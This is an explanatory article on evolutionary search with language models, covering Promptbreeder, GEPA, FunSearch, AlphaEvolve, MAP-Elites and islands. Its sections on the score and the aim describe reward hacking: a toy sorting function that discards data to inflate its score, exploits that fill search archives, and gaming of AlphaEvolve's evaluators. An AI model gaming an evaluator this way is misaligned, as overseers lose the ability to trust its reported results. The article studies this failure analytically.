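# Automated evolutionary search over prompts, programs and agent designs

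## The search loop and its parts

Automated evolutionary search is a method for improving text or code by trial and selection. A language model modifies a version that already works to some degree, a program runs and scores the result, and the versions that score well become the starting points for further changes. Researchers use the method to find faster algorithms and new mathematical constructions, and to improve prompts (the written instructions a language model receives) and AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. Computer scientists have used copying, variation and selection, ideas borrowed from biology, to solve engineering problems since the 1970s. In the newer systems, a language model that can read and write code produces the variation.

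### One loop, line by line

In its simplest form the search looks like this:

```
score the first candidate and store it in the archive

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose a candidate from the archive, favouring high scores
    child  = ask the language model to edit the parent
    score  = run the evaluator on the child
    store the child and its score in the archive

return the candidate with the highest score
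```

A *candidate* is one version of the prompt, program or agent design being improved. The *archive* holds earlier candidates, and *parent selection* is the rule for choosing which of them to change next. A *mutation* is a change that turns an old candidate into a new one. The *evaluator* is the automatic procedure that runs a candidate and returns its score. An *iteration* is one pass through the loop, and a candidate's *lineage* is its chain of ancestors back to the first candidate.

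Working systems add detail to each step of the search loop. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a version in which the prompt shows the model not only the parent but also a set of top-scoring programs and a random sample of the rest, with their results, and asks for an improvement. The model seldom has to rewrite the whole program. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, the model returns blocks that each pair a passage of the parent with a replacement, and a parser applies them, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains. The archive has limited space, so AlphaEvolve ranks the stored programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it fills up.

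People do most of their work before the first iteration. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, lists what the user supplies: a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program that is typically naive, and an evaluation function, which the system cannot modify. The problem statement goes into the prompt, so it influences which edits the model proposes. It doesn't affect which edits survive, because that depends on the numbers the evaluation function returns.

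Some newer designs loosen the fixed rule for choosing parents. In Meta-Harness, cited in *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent reads every earlier candidate, along with its scores and run records, and decides what to change next.

### Three iterations of a toy search

In this invented example, an engineer wants a function that sorts lists of whole numbers quickly. Her evaluator generates 200 random lists, each with 1,000 numbers between 1 and 100, and runs the candidate on all of them. If any output is out of ascending order, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the number of lists it sorts per second. The first candidate scores 20. It is a bubble sort, a slow textbook method that swaps neighbouring numbers until none is out of place.

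| Iteration | Parent | Edit by the language model | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bubble sort (20) | Switches to insertion sort, which moves each number straight to its position | 45 |
| 2 | Insertion sort (45) | Switches to merge sort, a much faster method, but makes a mistake in the merging step | 0 |
| 3 | Insertion sort (45) | Removes repeated values before sorting | 3,000 |

The second edit was the best idea of the three, and a correct merge sort might have scored 500. But this one had a bug and scored zero, so it has little chance of becoming a parent. The third edit scores by far the highest because it removes repeated numbers before sorting. A list of 1,000 numbers between 1 and 100 contains at most 100 different values, so the function has at most a tenth of the list left to sort. Its output is in ascending order but is missing about 900 of the original numbers, which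 the evaluator doesn't detect because it doesn't count them.

In the fourth iteration, parent selection favours the new leader, and the model starts refining a function that loses data. The loop is working as designed, but if a correct merge sort appears later, its score of 500 will look worse than the leader's.

### From random edits to proposed ones

The older form of this search is genetic programming, which John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, set out in a 1992 book of that name. His encyclopedia article *Genetic Programming* (Koza, 1997) describes the steps. The computer generates thousands or millions of random programs, runs each one and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then picks programs with a probability based on fitness, and copies or alters them to fill the next generation. One alteration, crossover, swaps randomly chosen parts of two parents. Another,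 mutation, replaces a randomly chosen part of one parent with a new random part. Koza's rules guarantee that the offspring will run, but only selection uses information about what the programmer wants, and the edits are made without regard to the task. Such searches therefore need many attempts. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that classical methods need more than a million samples.

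*Evolution through Large Models* (2022), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, replaced random edits with edits by a language model trained on code. Such models learn partly from records of programmers' changes, so they can approximate the change a person would be likely to make next. In the main experiment, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which generated a simulated walking robot. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's work on mathematical problems, says that the system's edits, unlike those of the older method, follow the logic of the parent program and are "not random character flips".

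A model's edits are meaningful, but they favour some forms of program over others, and the evaluator can only choose among the candidates the model proposes. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured this bias by removing selection. They had a model mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. They counted the distinct structures each chain visited, ignoring details such as which way the agent turned. Classical random mutation visited about 143 structures per chain. The median chain of model edits visited about 10, and many chains ended up alternating between the same few programs. Wording made a large and unpredictable difference, and so did the choice of model. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached as many as 225 structures, while Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes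 never left its first. The experiment used a tiny programming language and mostly small models, so the figures may not carry over to a search in Python with a frontier model.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) compared evolutionary search with asking the model for a fresh solution many times and keeping the best. The models processed the same amount of text under both methods, and the comparison excluded programs that had exploited the scoring. Evolutionary search won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won the other three by 23–28%, all on the Heilbronn problem, in which points must be arranged so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Editing a good program kept producing improvements on that problem, while fresh attempts did almost as well on the other four tasks.

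### Search without training

Training a language model adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Evolutionary search usually leaves the weights alone. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that discovery in AlphaEvolve happens entirely at inference time, while the finished model is in use, with no training on the target problem. The model stays the same from the first edit to the last, but the archive changes, which changes the examples that go into the prompt.

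The search therefore produces text. A person can read a candidate, compare it line by line with its parent and delete it, none of which is possible with a change spread across billions of weights. Keeping the model's weights fixed is only a convention, however, and some systems also train the model. *Evolution through Large Models* used its evolved robot programs to train a further model, and ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover both train the model on the problem during the search.

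### Prompts, programs and scaffolds

The loop works on anything that a language model can rewrite and a computer can score. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) lists searches over programs, prompts and the memory designs that let an agent store and retrieve its experience. Promptbreeder, an early system, evolves prompts, and its evaluator tries each prompt on problems with known answers. AlphaEvolve evolves programs, and its evaluator runs the code and measures the result.

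Other systems evolve the *scaffold* (many papers say "harness"), the code around a language model that makes it an agent: its instructions, tools, memory and workflow. In *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, an agent analyses a planning problem, builds a mathematical model of it and writes the code to solve it. The system keeps these stages in a fixed order and evolves the reasoning steps and tool calls that the agent uses in them. To score a scaffold, the evaluator must run the whole agent on a set of tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own scaffold, so a successful edit also changes the agent that will make later edits.

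### The score and the aim

In all of these systems, the evaluator returns a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for the *true objective*. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not the evaluator measures it. In the toy search, the proxy score was the function's speed on lists that came out in order, and the true objective was a fast function that returns all of its input, sorted.

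*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses animal breeding to explain artificial selection. A horse breeder looks at the horses and decides which to mate. In evolutionary search, the computer selects automatically using a fitness function, which measures only what its author thought to include. The paper collects 32 anecdotes from researchers, including a real case similar to the toy example. An evolutionary search meant to repair a faulty sorting program produced one that returned an empty list, which the test scored as sorted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 accounts from machine learning more broadly and argues that today's language models can make such failures worse.

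Economists call the general problem *Goodhart's law*: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The adage comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists at least four mechanisms behind the law, two of which bear directly on this kind of search. If the score correlates imperfectly with the aim, picking the highest score also picks candidates whose score happens to overstate their worth. Hard optimization can also push candidates out of the range in which the correlation held, as it did when the sorting function began to discard numbers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, in which further optimization of the measure doesn't advance the goal, from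 a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur.

*Gaming the evaluator* means raising the proxy score without serving the true objective. Papers call it "reward hacking" or "objective hacking". The term does not imply intent; the model's removal of the duplicates may have been only an attempted speed-up. Bäuerle and colleagues found that gaming was a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments.

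An engineer who read the third candidate of the toy search would probably have spotted the missing numbers within a minute, but a full-scale search produces too many candidates for her to read. An AlphaEvolve run can last several days and generate many tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and Bäuerle and colleagues see limited value in showing a user all of them. Because the loop keeps what the evaluator rewards, the central question about these systems is what they keep when nobody reads each candidate.

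Parent selection makes the question more pressing because it can spread scoring errors as easily as real improvements. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single candidate with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and fill the population with its descendants. In the comparison of search strategies by tokens, three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run, on a transaction-scheduling problem, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, so anyone who read only the top ten would have found no honest solution to compare them with.

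## Evolving prompts

Prompts are the simplest candidates to evolve, because the evaluator often only has to count correct answers. Their wording can greatly affect accuracy. In tests for *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), Google's PaLM 2 model solved 60.5% of a set of school maths problems when given detailed instructions to plan and to check its calculations, and 77.9% when instructed to work "in a step by step way".

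An earlier system, Automatic Prompt Engineer, had a model write prompts and then repeatedly rewrite the best ones. Its developers saw little improvement after three rounds and stopped repeating the rewriting step. Fernando and colleagues thought the prompts had become too similar, so they designed Promptbreeder to keep them varied.

### Promptbreeder

Each candidate in Promptbreeder is a set of texts, which the paper calls a unit. It contains two *task prompts* and a *mutation prompt*. The model uses the first task prompt to work through the question and the second to state its final answer. The mutation prompt gives instructions for rewriting the task prompts. Some runs add two or three worked examples.

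The user supplies one sentence, such as "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". Promptbreeder joins it to a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and the model's continuation becomes a task prompt. The system repeats this to fill a population of 50 units. The starting prompts differ widely, from an instruction to turn the words into equations to "Draw a diagram representing the problem."

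Selection works by tournament. The system picks two units at random and compares their accuracy on batches of 100 training questions. The winner stays unchanged, and a mutated copy of it replaces the loser. Each generation pairs off the whole population once, and a typical run lasts 20 to 30 generations. A mediocre unit can survive for a while if it is paired with worse ones, which helps preserve variety.

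For each mutation, the system picks one of nine methods at random. They fall into five classes:

| Class | How it makes the new prompt | Children that beat their parent (school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Rewrites one task prompt, or writes a fresh hint from the problem description | 12% |
| From the population | Continues a list of current prompts, or of past winners in the lineage | 11–26% |
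| Hyper-mutation | Changes the mutation prompt, then applies it to the task prompt | 23–42% |
| Lamarckian | Reads a correct worked solution and guesses the instruction behind it | 6% |
| Crossover and shuffling | Swaps in another unit's task prompt, or replaces worked examples | Not reported |

In one of the list methods, the system lists prompts from worst to best but deliberately tells the model that they run from best to worst. When told the true order, the model tended to produce near-copies of the last entry.

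Hyper-mutation makes the system self-referential. In an ordinary mutation, the new task prompt is P′ = LLM(M + P), where P is the old task prompt, M is the mutation prompt and the plus sign joins the two texts. Hyper-mutation first computes M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is the instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", and then uses M′ to rewrite the task prompt. Nothing scores M′ directly, but it belongs to the same unit as the task prompts it produces, so it spreads if those prompts outscore their competitors. Fernando and colleagues point out that the self-reference is limited, because the system can change how it generates candidates but not how it evaluates them.

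The high success rates for hyper-mutation suggest that the extra level helps, and removing any of the self-referential parts lowered performance in nearly all of the paper's tests. But some of the counted improvements were probably luck. If a prompt's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 random questions has a standard deviation of four percentage points.

These results date from 2023 and come from a model that is now several generations old. Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on the school maths problems, where a rival automatic method had reached 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Promptbreeder's best prompt was the single word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. For recognising hate speech, the search produced two long prompts full of criteria, which raised accuracy from 80% to 89%.

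Selection preserved only the wording that affected the score. In runs with worked examples, the examples contributed most to the score, and the task prompts often became nonsensical. One evolved prompt for arithmetic problems consisted of two dates, "08-02-2013 - 09-02-2013". The best prompts for a set of commonsense questions wrongly described them as math word problems, an error carried over from the problem description, and scored 85.4%.

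### From recombining prompts to diagnosing errors

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stayed closer to the classical genetic algorithm. The search starts with a group of prompts, some written by people and some by a model, and picks two parents with probability proportional to their scores. The model then follows a fixed instruction to combine the parents into one prompt (crossover) and alter the result (mutation). Once there are as many new prompts as old ones, the system keeps the better half of the two groups combined. A second version compares two prompts and alters only the parts that differ, on the reasoning that wording shared by good prompts is probably useful.

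Hand-written instructions averaged 71.1% on seven language-understanding tasks with Alpaca-7b, a small open model, while the two versions of EvoPrompt averaged 76.3% and 77.1%. Most of the gain came from one task, distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones, where the hand-written instruction scored about 50%.

In EvoPrompt, the model that writes the new prompt sees the parents' wording but not the questions they got wrong. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which its makers presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, supplies that information. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from the observation that a run of a language model leaves a readable record: its reasoning, its tool calls and often an error message from the evaluator. A bare score discards all of this. One iteration of GEPA goes as follows:

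1. Choose a parent and run it on three training tasks, recording everything the model and the evaluator write.
2. Show a model the parent prompt, the records, the scores and the evaluator's comments. Ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it if the score has not improved.
4. Score a surviving prompt on a larger validation set and add it to the archive.

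The paper includes several versions of a prompt for PUPA, a privacy task. The model receives a user's private query and must write a request to an outside model without revealing personal details. The score combines the quality of the final answer with the amount of private information leaked.

| Version | Score | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.3 | Two sentences asking for a request that preserves privacy |
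| 2 | 91.0 | Rules for removing names, dates, places and links, and for identifying what the user needs |
| 4 | 94.4 | Advice for particular cases, such as stating that a character profile is fictional |
| 5 | 94.7 | More details to hide, including client names and contract terms, and a list of common mistakes |

The first rewrite produced about 70% of the total gain by spelling out what the starting prompt had left unstated. The last step added only 0.2 points on about a hundred examples, which is too little to show that version 5 is better than version 4.

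### Pareto selection

GEPA also changes the rule for choosing parents. Always editing the prompt with the best average tends to trap the search, because the model keeps refining one strategy after it has stopped improving. GEPA looks at the scores task by task. In this invented example, four prompts have scores on four validation tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
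|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | **90** | 80 | 20 | 70 | 50% |
| B | 60 | 70 | **90** | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| C | 40 | 50 | 20 | **90** | 50 | 25% |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 65 | 0% |

The algorithm finds the highest score on each task, shown in bold, and keeps every prompt that achieves it on at least one task. It then removes any prompt that another *dominates* by scoring at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. The remaining prompts form the *Pareto front*. Each prompt in the front has a chance of becoming the next parent proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the highest score.

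Prompt C has the worst average but stays in the search because it is the only one that handles task 4. It may contain an instruction that the others lack, and a descendant could combine that instruction with better general advice. Prompt D has the second-best average, but A does at least as well on every task, so there is no reason to keep D. Averages matter again only at the end, when GEPA returns the prompt with the highest one.

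*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reconstructs the ancestry of a prompt evolved for a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In that search, the Pareto rule kept one candidate available as a parent despite its lower average score.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule by changing only the system's parent selection. Over four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the Pareto rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always choosing the best prompt raised it by 6.1, and keeping a short list of the best raised it by 5.1. The rule has a weakness when scores are noisy, because a prompt can lead on a single task by luck and then use up iterations as a parent.

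GEPA has its own form of crossover for systems that contain several prompts. It combines the improved prompts from two lineages that have improved different ones. This raised the average score slightly with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it with Qwen3 8B.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

GEPA's best-known result is a comparison with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times and adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. The paper measures effort in *rollouts*, each of which is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B on held-out tests:

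| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
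| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA raised scores by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for GRPO. The paper's figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score prompts on the validation set, and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tries to reduce the number used this way.

GEPA's large leads over GRPO are on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search for documents and the evaluator's feedback can include the ones it missed. GEPA passes that information to the model that writes the prompt, while GRPO receives only a number. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where instructions can help less, though the six-point difference is about two of the test's 30 problems.

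The comparison favours GEPA when only a limited number of rollouts is practical. It doesn't show how well reinforcement learning could do with more rollouts, and according to the paper it often uses hundreds of thousands. The main GRPO experiments also trained only a small set of added weights, though training the whole model on HoVer produced a similar gap between GEPA and GRPO.

The two approaches can also work together. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts for another model. The trained model's prompts outperformed GEPA's. The paper attributes this to their concrete procedures, which made the second model compute and check its work, while GEPA's prompts gave more abstract advice.

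### Prompt evolution in 2026

By 2026, GEPA had become both a standard method and a standard baseline. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a general-purpose coding assistant that can run GEPA without a dedicated program, by following a user's description of the algorithm in ordinary language.

Newer work questions how much the evolutionary part contributes. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) evolved a HotpotQA prompt with a very small model and found that searching through more generations added only 0.028 to the score. The gain might be larger with a stronger model.

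*ESPO* (2026) replaces the evolutionary loop with a statistical procedure that sorts errors before proposing changes. It criticises evolved prompts for "prompt bloat", the tendency of each iteration to add rules and exceptions. GEPA's prompts were 1.87 times as long as ESPO's on average, and less accurate when both methods began from the same weak prompt. Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA's prompts as compact, but they compared GEPA with a method that fills its prompts with worked examples.

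Higher scores can come from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. In the MATH-500 experiment, GEPA raised accuracy on held-out problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* attributes part of the gain to rules about the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned near-misses into matches with the answer key. This helps users who want answers in that form, but the proxy score improved more than the model's mathematical ability.

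### Transfer to other models and tasks

A prompt's effect can depend on quirks of the model. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's score, so that the search favoured prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt still asked for the right task but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier system, evolves varied collections of prompts that make a model fail. If a helpful prompt also relies on a quirk of one model, its benefit may disappear when the user changes models.

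The original evidence on transferring prompts between models was encouraging. Agrawal and colleagues evolved prompts with Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA.

Later tests found less consistent benefits. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) evolved prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 100% on an algebra test and 94.4% on a graduate-level science test with them. The prompts helped some other models slightly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both tests with a hand-written prompt. These differences are hard to interpret because the tests appear, from the percentages, to have had only 36 questions each, so one question would be worth nearly three points.

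*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved optimized prompts between eight models while keeping the chess puzzles the same. A prompt made for Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models. The prompt made for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the other seven worse. The researchers had picked each prompt by its best single run on these same puzzles, which probably exaggerates the gains on the model it was made for but doesn't explain why a prompt would harm other models.

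*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) suggests that instructions about the structure of the task should still work on a different model, but phrasing that exploits one model's habits should not. Its HotpotQA prompt scored 77.0 on the model it evolved with and between 75.7 and 86.9 on three others. These scores fit that idea, though a strong model might have scored well with any sensible prompt.

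An optimized prompt may also do poorly on a different task. *TextReg* (2026) uses the term *prompt distributional overfitting* for optimization that improves the training score but widens the gap between that score and performance on different data. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem, because such a prompt can still do well on held-out questions from the same source and fail on harder or slightly different ones. *TextReg* finds that these prompts often grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions.

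### Overfitting to the scoring examples

GEPA encourages narrow detail by instructing the model that writes the prompts to include all "niche and domain specific factual information" from the examples, because the model that uses the prompt may not have that information later. The HotpotQA prompt therefore includes advice about looking up the population of the Madeira archipelago. The last version printed for the privacy task contains a person's full name as an example of what to remove, apparently copied from a private query in the training data. The score measured leaks in the outgoing requests and did not count names in the prompt itself.

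With a small validation set, the search can also pick a prompt that scored well by chance. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two optimized prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples. At that development accuracy, chance alone gives a score on 24 examples a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, so the development set was too small to separate the two prompts. The search also changed little, since the original prompt and every alternative failed on the same 49 of the 120 held-out examples.

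A larger held-out test can show how much of a gain is real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that researches questions and cites its sources. The search selected prompts on 24 tasks, and the researchers tested the winner on 500 tasks that shared no topics with those 24. The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. The paper attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge, not to memorized answers.

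These estimates depend on keeping the test examples out of the search. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), test accuracy was 95.3% when the optimizer received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. The paper also warns against comparing published scores for different methods directly, because studies differ in how they split the data, which model they use, which prompt they start from and what feedback the optimizer receives.

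## Evolving programs

A prompt's score depends on how a model happens to answer a sample of questions. Programs can be scored more reliably, because a computer can run them, time them and often check their output exactly. The best-known discoveries from evolutionary search with language models have come from evolving programs, many of them with Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025).

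### FunSearch

FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. A *cap set* is a collection of points in which no three different points add up to zero in every position, modulo 3 (so 3 and 6 count as 0). The goal is to find the largest cap set for a given n. There are far too many collections to try them all. When n = 8, there are 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025) puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10^779.

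FunSearch prompts the model for a short program instead of a list of points. In the version described in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which is a reimplementation, the model writes a *priority function*, which takes a point and returns a number. A fixed program then goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one to a set unless it would complete a forbidden triple. The score is the size of the finished set.

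In two dimensions, for example, a priority function might put (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) first. The fixed program adds all four. It skips (2,2) because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which counts as (0,0). Each of the other four points also completes a forbidden triple, so the score is 4. Since the program skips every forbidden point, even a nonsensical priority function produces a valid cap set, though it may be small in higher dimensions.

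FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). The researchers read the evolved programs and discovered a symmetry in the solutions. They then restricted the search to symmetric versions of the building blocks from which mathematicians construct large cap sets. One of them told Dharna and colleagues that this quickly led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the lower bound on C, the constant for which the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like C^n. *X-evolve* later raised the lower bound to 2.2203 by searching dimensions that FunSearch had not explored. The upper bound is 2.756.

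FunSearch worked with small models and needed millions of samples. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) applied FunSearch to a problem about permutations and found no improvement from larger models. It also notes that programs evolved for one size of a problem tend to do poorly on other sizes.

### How AlphaEvolve makes and tests a candidate

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that removes many of FunSearch's limits:

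| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators in parallel |
| Model samples it needs | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of stronger models | No benefit | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, feedback and background material |
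| Number of scores | One | One or more |

**Editable regions.** The user places a pair of comment lines around each passage that AlphaEvolve may change. The code inside is the starting point and can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same constant. Everything outside stays fixed, including the evaluation function. In Google's cloud service for AlphaEvolve, the model sees only the editable code by default, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. The markers don't restrict what the changed code does when it runs, so the evaluator may still need protection from it.

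Novikov and colleagues give an example of an AlphaEvolve prompt for improving a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version that labelled 79.6% of images correctly, followed by the current one at 86.2%. After these come instructions for formatting edits and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, code or whole papers to the prompt. AlphaEvolve can also vary the wording at random and have the model write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database much as Promptbreeder's mutation prompts do.

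**The edit.** The model explains its plan, in this case a larger network with safeguards against overfitting, and returns its find-and-replace edits, together called a *diff*. One of them, slightly simplified, is:

```
find:          return optax.adam(learning_rate)
replace with:  return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

This line switches to a training method that discourages large weights. The text to find must match the parent exactly.

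In 2025, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. The cloud service has used Gemini 4 Argon by default since late October 2026 and allows up to 100,000 programs in one run.

**The evaluation cascade.** Testing every candidate fully would waste computing time, so the user can arrange the tests in a cascade, from quickest to slowest. A candidate moves on only if it has done well enough so far. Suppose 1,000 candidates take a ten-second test, 300 of them go on to a five-minute test, and 30 reach a one-hour test. This takes about 58 hours of computing, compared with 1,000 hours if every candidate took the one-hour test. However, a cascade also discards programs that do badly on small cases but would have done well on large ones.

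The evaluator can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one score, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

### MAP-Elites and islands

AlphaEvolve's archive, which Novikov and colleagues call a program database, uses ideas from two older methods that keep a search from filling up with near-copies of one good program.

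*MAP-Elites* sorts programs by features other than the score, such as length, and keeps the best program of each kind. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the designer divides each feature into ranges to form a grid of cells. A new program enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there.

In this invented example, the programs sort lists, the score is the number of lists per second, and the features are code length and memory use:

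| | Under 20 lines | 20–50 lines | Over 50 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little extra memory | A: 45 | B: 300 | Empty |
| Much extra memory | C: 200 | D: 500 | E: 650 |

Three new programs arrive:

- F has 30 lines, needs little memory and scores 350. It replaces B.
- G has 40 lines, needs much memory and scores 480. It loses to D, so it doesn't enter the grid.
- H has 70 lines, needs little memory and scores 90. It fills the empty cell.

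The grid now looks like this:

| | Under 20 lines | 20–50 lines | Over 50 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little extra memory | A: 45 | F: 350 | H: 90 |
| Much extra memory | C: 200 | D: 500 | E: 650 |

An archive of the six highest scores would have kept B and G and dropped A and H. The grid keeps H because it is the only long program that needs little memory. A later edit might make H fast. GEPA's Pareto rule similarly keeps prompts that are the best at one task.

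The grid also partly protects against a faulty score. The function that discarded duplicates in the earlier toy search scored 3,000, but it could occupy only one of these cells. Its descendants could still take over other cells if they differed in length or memory use.

*Islands* are separate populations that occasionally exchange members. Because they evolve mostly on their own, a strong program on one island can't immediately take over the others. In AgenticEvolve, the islands form a ring, and each periodically receives some of the best programs from its two neighbours. Other systems replace the worst islands with copies of the best on a fixed schedule.

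Yan and colleagues object that a fixed schedule ignores whether an island is still improving. Their system, PACEvolve, measures the fraction of the remaining gap that each improvement closes:

R = (old best error − new best error) / (old best error − target error)

If the target error is zero, a fall from 10 to 8 and a later fall from 1 to 0.8 both give R = 0.2, so small late gains count as much as large early ones. When a running average of R falls too low, the island borrows from another island or goes back to an earlier state. Going back also removes recent failures from the prompt, which helps because Yan and colleagues found that a long record of failed attempts leads the model to keep proposing similar ideas.

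### The 48-multiplication method

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method recursively gives 49 for 4×4 matrices. Saving one more matters because the entries can themselves be matrices, so the method can be used repeatedly to multiply larger ones. The work needed to multiply two n×n matrices then grows as n^2.793, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method.

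The candidates in this search were programs that look for multiplication methods. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. The initial program started from random terms and adjusted them gradually until their sum came close to the array. The evaluator ran each candidate from several random starting points and scored it on the smallest number of terms it reached and how often it reached that number. Before checking a result, the evaluator rounded the entries in the terms to whole or half numbers, so that an approximate solution could not count as exact.

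In the example Novikov and colleagues give, 15 successive mutations rewrote much of the initial program. The mutations added a penalty that pulled entries towards whole and half numbers, and random noise to help the search escape dead ends. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes.

The white paper describes the 4×4 result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in 56 years, but MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a trick Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 already needed only 48 multiplications. Winograd's trick can't be applied recursively, as Strassen's method can, because it assumes that xy equals yx, which is generally false when x and y are matrices. The white paper acknowledges methods of this kind in a footnote.

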